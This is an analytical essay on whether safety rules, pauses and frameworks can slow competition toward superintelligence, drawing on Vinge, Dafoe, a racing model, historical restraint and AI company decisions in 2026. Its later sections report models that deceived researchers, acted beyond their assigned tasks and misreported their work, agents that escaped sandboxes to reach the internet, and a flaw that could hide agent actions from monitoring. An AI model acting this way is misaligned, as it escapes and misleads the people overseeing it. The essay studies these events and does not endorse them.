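| Hardware build-up | Chip stocks grow during a pause, and models afterwards improve in a sudden jump | Chip orders fall, and progress resumes at its old pace |
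| Less careful actors | Researchers and computing power move beyond the rule's reach | They stay, or other countries adopt the rule |
| Protected incumbents | New companies give up because of compliance costs | New companies keep reaching the frontier |
| False assurance | Developers drop other safeguards after a test, and models that passed cause serious harm | Other safeguards remain, and models that passed cause fewer incidents |

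Several of these comparisons require a forecast made before the practice begins. For Anthropic's six-week postponement, forecasters would have to record in advance when they expect each developer to reach a certain level of ability. If Anthropic then reached it six weeks late and its rivals were on time, the postponement would have changed Anthropic's position but not the speed of the field. If the rivals were late too, researchers would still have to find out whether the rivals had slowed down in response or run into problems of their own.

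## The argument that competition makes rules ineffective

A delay or a safety test changes the path only if competitors don't cancel its effect. When Vinge asked in a 1993 essay whether people could avoid the singularity, he thought competitors would always cancel the effect of such measures. His answer is still the usual reply to proposals for restraining AI.

### Vinge's premises

Vinge mentions stories in which laws forbid machines that resemble the human mind, as in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, and explains why real laws of this kind would fail. His argument has three premises:

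- People can build superhuman AI.
- Every advance in automation gives its owner a compelling economic, military or even artistic advantage.
- Some actor will always take that advantage, whatever the law says.

Vinge concluded that a ban only ensures that someone else reaches superintelligence first. He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it, so better warnings wouldn't stop it.

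Vinge was least certain about the first premise. At a 1992 workshop he describes, most participants expected computers to match the raw power of the human brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most scientists believed, in which case computers might be ten billion times too weak. If so, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. Clock speeds did stall around 2005, but computing power kept growing because chips performed more operations in parallel. That growth removes one reason to doubt the premise but doesn't prove it.

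Even if all three premises are true, rules could still affect the path to superintelligence. If a ban in one country means that another country builds superintelligence first, the ban has changed who builds it, which is part of the path, possibly for the worse. Vinge's conclusion is only that a law cannot prevent superintelligence, and it depends mostly on the premise that someone will always take the advantage.

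### Competition as an explanation of history

Allan Dafoe developed a more general version of this premise in his academic work on technological determinism, the view that technology follows a logic of its own and shapes society more than people's choices shape technology. While director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, he explained it in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation.

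Historians who study an invention closely usually find people arguing, guessing and making choices, so many of them reject determinism. Dafoe thinks they are right about the details but wrong about long-run trends. He compares them to scientists who explain ripples on the sea by wind and falling rocks, and who dismiss a colleague for noticing that the water rises when the Moon is overhead. The colleague has found a real pattern without being able to explain how the Moon moves water.

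Dafoe attributes the long-run patterns to selection. A community can choose its own technology and way of life for a while, but it needs resources to survive, so it competes economically with others, and it may eventually have to defend itself. If one group adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger, the others must adopt it too or lose resources to that group. Dafoe writes that technology opens the door and military and economic competition "forces us through". Military competition can have this effect even when wars are rare, because governments adopt technologies in anticipation of a threat, much as engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for the aircraft to crash.

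His main example is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century, brought gunmaking under central control and paid gunsmiths not to make guns. Historians disagree about how completely Japan gave up firearms, but its military technology fell far behind Europe's. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and heavy guns, demanded that Japan open to trade, and promised to return with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

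The example supports Dafoe's claim that a society can't ignore a powerful technology forever, but the Japanese policy lasted more than two centuries before competition defeated it. Japan was an island that stronger states left alone, and AI developers have no such protection from one another. How long restraint lasts therefore depends on how soon a rival can exploit it.

Competitive pressure also varies. *Technological Change and the International System* finds that, over the past two hundred years, states adopted technology faster when international power was less concentrated. This supports Dafoe's mechanism, but it also suggests that the pressure is weaker when power is more concentrated. Dafoe himself says that military competition has declined a great deal in modern times. The study covers the adoption of existing technologies, however, and a state may feel less pressure to invent something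 that no rival has yet.

### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) conjectures that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. This "technological completion conjecture" concerns the very long run and doesn't mention competition. Funding one field instead of another changes the order in which capabilities arrive, but as general knowledge and instruments improve, even a neglected technology comes to need only a small effort to develop.

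Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop even with unlimited time. Or people might never develop a technology that they could, even though research in general continues. A permanent, worldwide ban on superintelligence would be an example of the second, so anyone who uses the conjecture to show that such a ban must fail is assuming what they want to prove.

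The conjecture also has no dates, so it would be true whether superintelligence arrived in 2028 or in the year 5000. Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability doesn't mean using it, and that its consequences may depend on the order of inventions, on the laws and culture around them, on choices and on chance. Elsewhere in the essay he compares prediction to following a traveller whose position after one hour may be unpredictable even if she is sure to reach her destination within five. The early, less predictable period may be the important one for AI policy.

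### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition could make developers careless even if all of them would prefer to be careful. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

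A team's own success is worth 1 to it and a disaster is worth 0. Another team's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. At µ = 1, skipping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest capability to the highest.

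If two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 both choose complete safety, and neither knows either team's capability, each succeeds half the time and there are no disasters. If one team then reduces its safety to 0.8, it wins 68% of the time. Its AI works in 80% of those cases, so its overall chance of success rises from 50% to about 54%. Its rival's chance falls to 32%, which gives the rival a reason to cut corners too.

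The teams stop when neither can gain by changing its own safety level alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. If there are n teams, cutting safety by a small amount x raises a team's chance of winning by x/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s·e, so the gain is x·s·e/µ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster, x, in the 1/n of races that the team would have won anyway. Gain and cost are equal when

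s = µ / (e·n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. In the example, s is 1/2. Each team now succeeds only 25% of the time, and half of all races end in disaster. Both teams are worse off than if both had stayed safe, but a team that returns to safety alone helps the other to win.

Adding teams raises the risk of disaster, from 50% with two teams to 67% with three and 80% with five. This happens because each team wins less often and so is less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while cutting corners improves its chances of winning as much as before.

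Information about capabilities also increases the danger. The model gives the following risks of disaster for two teams with µ = 1.

| Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that learns it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks, and a strong team that learns its rival is close has to take risks to stay ahead. Suppose enmity is 1, so that each team considers losing as bad as a disaster, and both know their capabilities are 0.9 and 0.7. The weaker team would drop all its precautions if that let it win. To stay ahead, the stronger team can therefore keep a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80% risk of disaster. If the weaker team's capability were 0.1, the leader could keep a safety level of 0.8.

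Two of these effects have exceptions. At low enmity, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own (see the table's second row). Extra teams can also reduce the risk slightly if capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others.

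### What happens when a rule enters the race

Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't include a law, but adding one is easy. In the first example, where neither team knew its own or its rival's capability, suppose a law requires both teams to keep a safety level of at least 0.9. Both would choose exactly 0.9, the risk of disaster would fall from 50% to 10%, and each team's chance of success would rise from 25% to 45%. Both teams should therefore want the law, even though each would break it if no one would notice.

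Vinge's argument is about a law that binds only some competitors. If the law applies to one team and the other knows this, the unregulated team does best by choosing a safety level of about 0.75. It wins 64% of the time, and the total risk of disaster is about 20%. That is twice the risk when the law binds both teams, but much less than the 50% risk with no law. The unregulated team has less need to take risks when its rival is slower. The regulated team also benefits, since its chance of success rises from 25% to about 33%.

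A rule can reduce the danger even if it lets an unregulated team win, provided that team adjusts its safety precautions to the level of competition. If the team takes large risks whatever its rivals do, perhaps because it doesn't believe AI is dangerous, a rule that binds only its rivals could increase the total risk by making that team more likely to win.

The model also assumes that teams choose their safety level once, know how much risk it involves, and all feel the same enmity. Real developers make thousands of decisions over several years and disagree about the risk. The model is best used to check whether a conclusion follows from competition alone, and it shows that competition does not by itself make rules useless.

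It also warns that publishing how close each developer is to superintelligence could intensify the race, whereas evidence that a rival is keeping its precautions could make an agreement possible. The two kinds of information are hard to separate because an outside evaluator who tests a model's safety also learns how capable it is.

### How many competitors there are

Vinge's phrase "someone else" implies that there are always plenty of willing competitors. That is plausible for ordinary software, which anyone with a computer can write, but frontier AI has far fewer potential builders. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the most advanced chips. Few companies can pay for tens of thousands of these chips, plus the buildings and electricity needed to run them, and also hire people who know how to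 use them.

If only five organisations can build a frontier model, a rule that binds all five stops everyone for now. But more organisations will be able to build one as costs fall. Suppose a certain level of ability costs $1 billion to reach today, and better methods and chips cut that cost by two-thirds every year. After four years it would cost about $12 million, which thousands of companies could afford. A rule can therefore work well for a few years, while few organisations can build such a model, but enforcement then becomes much harder.

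Dafoe doubts that anyone can hold back a breakthrough for long once the computing power it needs is cheap. The basic method for training neural networks existed long before it became important, because computing power was too expensive. Once any doctoral student could afford to experiment, he argues, someone was bound to discover how useful the method was. He therefore thinks many claims of path dependence are exaggerated. This is a good argument against relying on secrecy about ideas, but it also implies that the price of computing power affects when a breakthrough happens, and governments can influence that price.

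### Whether the first builder gains anything

Grace (2023) argues in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* that the race to advanced AI may differ from an ordinary arms race because the winner could be the AI itself. In an ordinary arms race, the side that gets ahead can use its weapons. But a government that builds a superintelligence it can't control has no advantage over its rival, since both are at the mercy of the same system.

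In the race model, Grace's argument is a reason to reject an enmity of 1, because a rival's success, however unwelcome, is less bad for almost anybody than a disaster that kills everyone. At an enmity of 0.5, two teams that know nothing about capabilities choose complete safety. Teams with more information still take considerable risks, so agreeing with Grace is not enough to end the race.

The competitors also have to believe that the danger is real. A company that thinks its own system has a 1% chance of escaping control will behave very differently from one that thinks the chance is 50%, even if both are equally afraid of losing. Evidence about how hard AI systems are to control can therefore affect the intensity of the race as well as the quality of the safeguards. For a long time before superintelligence, more capable AI also gives its owner an advantage in business and probably in war.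 Competitors could keep pursuing these smaller rewards until the next advance is no longer in their interest, without knowing where that point is.

### Technologies that people have held back

If some actor always takes an advantage, history should contain few valuable technologies that people could have developed but didn't. Matuschak's notes on Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) give examples of technologies that safety concerns have slowed despite their likely economic value, including medical research, nuclear energy, geoengineering, recreational drugs, and work on genetics and human reproduction. Grace considers it basic and obvious that people should at least consider not building potentially dangerous machines, either instead of or in addition to building safer ones first. According to the notes, Grace also sees a double standard when people who set out to build something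 like a god dismiss a slowdown because coordinating people seems hard.

The governance researcher Matthijs Maas argued in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that restraint is more common in history than people assume. It is easy to overlook partly because a technology nobody built leaves little evidence.

The best-known case is recombinant DNA, made by joining genes from different organisms. In 1974 a group of leading biologists, worried that altered bacteria might spread disease, asked colleagues everywhere to suspend certain experiments. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on voluntary guidelines, which Quartz says still influence genetics. The guidelines matched precautions to the estimated risk. Low-risk work could proceed in ordinary laboratories, riskier work needed sealed facilities and weakened bacteria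 that couldn't survive outside, and the most dangerous experiments were to wait. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as evidence of safety accumulated.

Asilomar shows that competing scientists can pause their work for a while without a world government to force them. But the pause lasted less than a year, covered only some experiments, and was meant to let the work resume safely. The field was small and depended heavily on public money, so the institution that paid for the research could set conditions, and commercial biotechnology had hardly begun. AI companies raise their own money and have customers waiting. Biologists could also test whether weakened bacteria survived outside the laboratory, but nobody has an equally direct test of whether a superintelligence would stay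 under control.

Blue and Hogan (2024) object to the Asilomar model itself. They criticise the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, for adopting the model's name and some of its problems. The institute held an invitation-only conference that produced the Asilomar AI principles, and later called for a temporary pause so that experts could develop rules. A small group of experts can agree quickly, but the people who will live with the technology have little say in what counts as a risk.

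Human cloning is a better match in one respect, because many countries refrained without a treaty that bound them all. Nobody has produced a verified human clone, although scientists cloned a sheep in 1996. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, a Chinese court sent him to prison. But restraint is easier here than in AI, because a country that edited its children's genes would wait about twenty years for any economic benefit, while a company that deploys a better AI model can profit within weeks.

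Nuclear weapons are a stricter test of Vinge's second and third premises. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but today only nine do. Many countries that could build them have chosen not to, partly because of inspections and partly because an ally protects them. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. However, these limits came after the first bomb, and limits that came only after the first superintelligent system might be too late.

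The 1972 convention banned biological weapons but provided no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme to employ tens of thousands of people. The ban therefore failed to stop a determined government, as Vinge would have predicted. But the United States, which had given up its own programme, did not lose the Cold War as a result. The Soviet Union gained much less from breaking the ban than the size of its programme would suggest.

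These cases refute the claim that people never hold back a useful technology, but they don't show that people can hold back superintelligence, because none of them combines quick profits, military value and a few private companies already close to the goal. The more useful lesson is that restraint lasted longest where cheating was easy to detect or brought little benefit.

### "If we slow down, China will win"

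The political version of Vinge's argument is that if American companies slow down, Chinese companies will build superintelligence first. The subject came up again in September 2026, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing. Two days later, the Atlantic Council published *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the companies' new commitments.

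Competition between American companies has a similar structure. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin describes it as a kind of prisoner's dilemma in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. He points out that both were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell after the calls for restraint. He also sees a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if a technology is possible, someone will eventually invent it.

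A prisoner's dilemma is a reason to have a binding rule. Each prisoner confesses because nothing stops the other from confessing, and both would be better off under an enforceable agreement to stay silent. A government can impose such an agreement on all the companies in its country, so the competition argument is strongest against voluntary promises and weaker against national laws. It is stronger again between countries, because no authority can impose a rule on both the United States and China.

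Whether a slowdown would let China win depends on the size of the American lead. Suppose that the leading American company is 24 months from superintelligence at its present speed and the leading Chinese company is 30 months away. If the American company slowed to 90% of its speed, it would take just under 27 months and still finish first. At 80%, it would take 30 months and lose its lead. Most published estimates of the actual lead are in months, which leaves room for a modest slowdown but not for a long unilateral pause.

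This calculation assumes that the Chinese company's speed doesn't change. But companies that are behind learn from the leaders' published methods and can train their models on the leaders' outputs, so they have less to copy if the leaders slow down. On the other hand, a slowdown in the United States might attract investors and researchers to Chinese companies.

The argument also assumes that China is racing towards the same goal and would refuse to stop. The Chinese government wants advanced AI, but it has no more interest than the American government in a system that nobody can control. Chinese officials can make the same argument by pointing to what American companies are doing. Each country's effort then gives the other a reason to continue, and both may misjudge how hard the other is trying. The United States started its atomic bomb project largely because it feared a German bomb. In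 late 1944, Allied investigators found that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned this, but the work continued.

People also differ on how bad a Chinese victory would be. Someone who thinks a superintelligence under the Chinese government's control would be as bad as human extinction has an enmity of 1 and will accept almost any risk to prevent it. People who consider it very bad, but much better than extinction, should be willing to give up some of the lead for better safeguards. In public debate, people often focus on who is ahead and don't say how bad they think losing would be.

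### If superintelligence were inevitable

Vinge argued that the singularity will come if it can, but he conceded that people still set its "initial conditions". He suggested that researchers could use this freedom to work not only on AI but also on what he called intelligence amplification, in which people and computers become more capable together. His examples included mixed teams of people and computers at chess tournaments, and decision-support programs that take guidance from their users as well as giving them information. He thought this route might be easier than pure AI because it starts from minds that already exist.

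Dafoe explains why such steering is difficult. Someone has to find two technical routes that would both work, even though knowing just one could make a company a fortune. Then they have to predict which route will have better consequences, including those of all the later inventions it makes possible. He still considers the idea very important because safety research depends on it. His example is the seat belt, which people could have invented before the car and had ready when cars became common.

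His career also suggests that he doesn't think competition is all-powerful. He left an academic institute to advise the leaders of DeepMind because he believes a great deal depends on who is in the room at critical moments in history and what ideas they bring.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, used the electric car to suggest a moderate view of path dependence. Early investment might not have made electric cars practical in the 1920s, but it could perhaps have brought modern ones forward by five or ten years. For superintelligence, a shift of that size could determine whether anyone knows how to control it when it arrives.

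## What AI companies' own rules have changed

A company can rewrite its own rules when a rival gets ahead, so competition is more likely to weaken company rules than laws. But company rules also apply to steps that few laws cover, such as training and internal deployment. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI revised safety frameworks, paused training, and withheld or postponed models. These episodes show what the rules changed, how long the changes lasted, what downsides they had, and whether rivals did the same.

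### How a safety framework works

A safety framework starts with a capability threshold, a description of abilities that would make a model dangerous in a certain way. Staff or outside evaluators test whether a model has reached the threshold. If it has, the developer must add certain safeguards before releasing the model or, in stricter cases, before developing it further.

OpenAI's April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It sets two thresholds for each area, High and Critical. A High model could make existing ways of causing severe harm much easier, and a Critical model could create new ones. In cybersecurity, a model would be Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A group of OpenAI staff reviews the test results and advises the company's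 leaders, who decide. High models need safeguards before release, while Critical models also need them during development. At the time, OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards would be enough for a Critical model, and the framework required it to halt development of such a model until it had.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, works in a similar way but groups safeguards into numbered levels. A later revision added new capability thresholds and kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon. It therefore applied the third level, which meant filtering questions about such weapons and better protecting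 the model's weights from theft. No accident had forced Anthropic to add these safeguards, so this is a fairly clear case of a framework changing a company's behaviour, although it did not change whether the model was released.

The developer writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests, judges the results and can change the framework itself. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its framework after finding that its upcoming model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The old version had not specified the safeguards for Critical models, so someone had to write them, and the rewrite was not necessarily evasion. But OpenAI was revising its strictest rule just as it was about to apply for the first time.

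### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of its safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, weakened that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In exchange, the new version promised regular risk reports and a public plan for improving safety. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while less careful ones continued.

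Suppose Anthropic has a model whose safeguards need four more months of work, and its nearest rival is one month behind. The old pledge would have required Anthropic to wait four months, but the new one would require a month at most, and perhaps no wait at all if Anthropic didn't consider a one-month lead significant. Amodei thinks American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the new pledge could seldom require a long pause.

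No pause was in progress when Anthropic made the revision, so it had no immediate effect on what the company built. The main harm was to the company's credibility. Outsiders could use the old pledge to predict what Anthropic would do when stopping was expensive. They cannot do that with a pledge the company withdraws before such a situation arises.

OpenAI had made its own framework conditional ten months earlier, in April 2025. That version lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly. Both companies' policies therefore came to depend more on what rivals do, as one would expect if competition weakens rules, although neither company abandoned its framework.

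### Whether companies keep voluntary promises

A company's quiet failure to keep a promise is harder to notice than its revision of one. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for such failures in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They studied 16 companies that had made eight commitments to the Biden administration, such as testing models before release and protecting unreleased weights. They divided the commitments into specific actions and gave each company points for the actions it had publicly shown it was taking.

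The 16 companies scored 52% on average, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. A company that protects its weights well but doesn't disclose its methods would score zero, and it may have good reasons for secrecy, since the details could help a thief. Even a perfect score would not prove that the commitments had changed anything, because a company might have tested its models anyway.

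For the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, regardless of what the companies had promised. The panel used public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five Ds. No company got better than a D for its preparations against existential risk. The institute campaigns against the race to superintelligence, and its choice of indicators reflects what it considers important. The grades are still useful for comparing companies, and they show that even the highest-ranked companies were far from convincing the experts that they could control superintelligence.

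### OpenAI's two training pauses

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the company used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them to find weaknesses, and expand monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued while the largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026).

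In the same post, OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity. It began releasing the model two days later and limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The rating therefore affected who could use some of Astra's abilities but did not lead to a long halt in development.

The second pause began on 20 September and covered training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models. It lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During that time, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from some environments and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

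OpenAI's security fixes stayed in place after its pause in training ended. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI barred its training environments from the internet, and that the overhaul also exposed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Some outside reviewers cannot confirm that the new defences are adequate. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, had found several other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

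It is hard to measure how much the new security standards and the pauses set OpenAI back. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting the standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it later said the September pause had also hurt it competitively. But a company has some interest in making its sacrifices sound large. The two pauses together stopped part of its training for about 25 days, yet OpenAI still launched Astra and two smaller GPT-6 models in September, so no one could tell from its release dates alone that it had paused. There is little sign that a rival stopped because OpenAI had.

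### The Astra model that OpenAI withheld

OpenAI planned to release an improved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but cancelled the launch in late September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model had not followed instructions in internal tests, had tried to deceive researchers and had taken actions beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026), citing the *New York Times*, similarly attributes the cancellation to the model's failure to meet safety standards.

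OpenAI's account was milder. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said it had wanted the model to be better at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what kind of work it had done. Both descriptions concern how the model behaved, but the thresholds in OpenAI's framework mainly concern what a model can do, so a model can be well below every threshold and still be too unreliable to release.

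For customers, this became a delay, though press reports called it a cancellation. On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it described as its most capable model for complex professional work. Bloomberg calls it a new version of Astra, which leaves open whether OpenAI trained GPT-6.1 further or returned to an earlier model. If GPT-6.2 is roughly what customers would otherwise have received in October, they waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for it.

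While OpenAI waited, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI's decision therefore changed which of its own models customers could buy for a few weeks. It may also have changed how GPT-6.2 behaves, but to establish that, someone would have to run both models through the tests that GPT-6.1 failed and publish the results.

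### Anthropic's delay

In the autumn, Anthropic postponed pre-training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January 2027, because it decided that its alignment and security should first meet a higher standard. In a November essay excerpted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei stresses that no incident or suspected incident prompted the decision. He will extend the delay if the company hasn't made enough progress by January, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

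Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports, and began building computing systems that should make model weights harder to steal. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from model-building to alignment, security and monitoring. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were to follow (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). A company can make up for some of a late start by improving its training methods while it waits, but this is harder when so many of the people who would improve them have moved to other work. The staff moves could therefore slow Anthropic for longer than the six weeks.

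How much the delay matters depends on the size of Anthropic's lead. If the company were three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up about half of that. If METR is right that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as they used to, six weeks of delay also forgoes as much progress as about 12 weeks would have before. The actual loss would be smaller, because work to improve existing models continues during the delay.

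Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. This was only one day's trading, less than two weeks after the company went public, and other news may have contributed. But the rise is evidence that investors do not always punish a company for slowing down.

OpenAI published an essay on the same day but did not match the delay. According to Business Standard, it argued for common industry standards, so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose out to faster competitors. Google kept releasing models after the head of its AI laboratory endorsed pacing in September. Its four releases came before Anthropic's announcement, so they are not evidence of how Google reacted to it.

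### Delays caused by rules, incidents and business

A rule caused a delay only if the company would not have delayed without it. By this test, rules account for less of the slowing in 2026 than one might think from the list of pauses.

OpenAI's August pause had at least two causes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* mentions both the July security incident and the early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code. The incident alone is enough to explain this. The longer hold on the largest training run looks more like an effect of the framework, because OpenAI wanted to validate its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment before continuing, and its rules for Critical models call for safeguards during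 development. But the incident was also evidence of how capable the models had become at hacking, so the two causes cannot be fully separated.

The September pause began when a model got onto the internet without permission and ended once OpenAI had made repairs. The GPT-6.1 case was different because a test revealed the problem before release. Routine testing mattered here, as did the company's willingness to act on a bad result. This is a counterexample to thezvi's doubt that bad results have consequences, but only for release, since OpenAI could still use what it had learned from the model to build the next one.

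Anthropic's delay came after the company set a new standard and found that it fell short. No incident or published threshold prompted the delay. Anthropic's old pledge would have encouraged this sort of caution, but the company had no obligation that outsiders could check to set the standard where it did, and nothing will oblige it to do so next time.

Commercial motives are present in all of these cases. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is both a safety problem and a bad product, and a business customer might refuse to buy it for either reason. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also postponed its stock market listing, which Altman attributed to the amount of safety work the company had to do. A company might also postpone a listing because it expects a better price later. Better protection for model weights has a business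 purpose too, since a stolen model is a lost investment.

The cause of a delay affects how much protection it offers. A pause that follows an incident comes too late to prevent it, and people might not be able to recover from an incident involving a superintelligence. A threshold can in principle stop a company before the first accident. Of the four delays in 2026, only the August hold was plausibly such a case, and it lasted weeks.

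### The "Race to the Top"

Amodei founded Anthropic partly on the theory that one company can improve the whole industry by adopting a good practice, showing that it is workable, and using market pressure to make others adopt it too. He calls this the "Race to the Top".

Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many people accept jobs at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can exert similar pressure. Competitors can also copy published safety techniques directly.

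The history of safety frameworks partly supports him. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed within three months, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. By the end of 2025, there were enough frameworks for METR to publish a comparison of their common elements. But governments also helped. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such policies, and California later required large developers to do so. Imitation can also weaken the frameworks, since loosening them spread from one company to another too.

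Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, objects that Anthropic has to lead on capability in order to lead on safety, and that this pushes its competitors to build superintelligence faster. He thinks leading on safety doesn't justify that acceleration, because he considers even the best current safety practice badly inadequate. He also has a smaller doubt about the recruitment example. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice without caring much about it, which may give other companies a false idea of what attracts staff.

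Others make the same complaint about speed. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, and that some accuse it of pushing the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. In November, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

Amodei accepts a tension in that being ahead speeds up the field but also lets a company pull others upwards with more force. He thinks the strategy still works from second place, but less powerfully. He argues that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that its record justifies the approach overall. thezvi replies that if a company can race to the top from second place, it has less reason to be first.

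The disagreement is about whether Anthropic's example speeds up safeguards more than its competition speeds up superintelligence. Suppose that without Anthropic, superintelligence would be 48 months away and adequate safeguards 54, so the safeguards would arrive six months late. If Anthropic brings the safeguards forward by four months and superintelligence forward by six, the safeguards arrive eight months late. If it brings the safeguards forward by six months and superintelligence forward by four, they arrive four months late. Nobody has measured either effect, but Amodei's examples of practices that spread are evidence that Anthropic speeds up safeguards, and the pressure its models put on competitors is evidence that it speeds up superintelligence.

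### Embedded evaluators as a test

Embedded evaluators are a good test of the theory because we can date the promise and see who copied it. Amodei committed Anthropic to them on 12 September 2026. Altman publicly agreed with the essay's call for pacing two and a half hours after it appeared. Musk had already endorsed it, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so that evening. OpenAI then promised to admit embedded evaluators too.

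The commitment therefore spread to Anthropic's closest competitor, but probably not in the way Amodei's recruitment story describes. Job candidates and customers could not have changed Altman's mind in one morning, but publicity or politics could have. Congress was under pressure to act on AI less than two months before the midterm elections, and Berkowitz suggests that slowing down voluntarily may have been the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. The White House Accord later that month added to the pressure, since its signatories agreed to independent evaluation.

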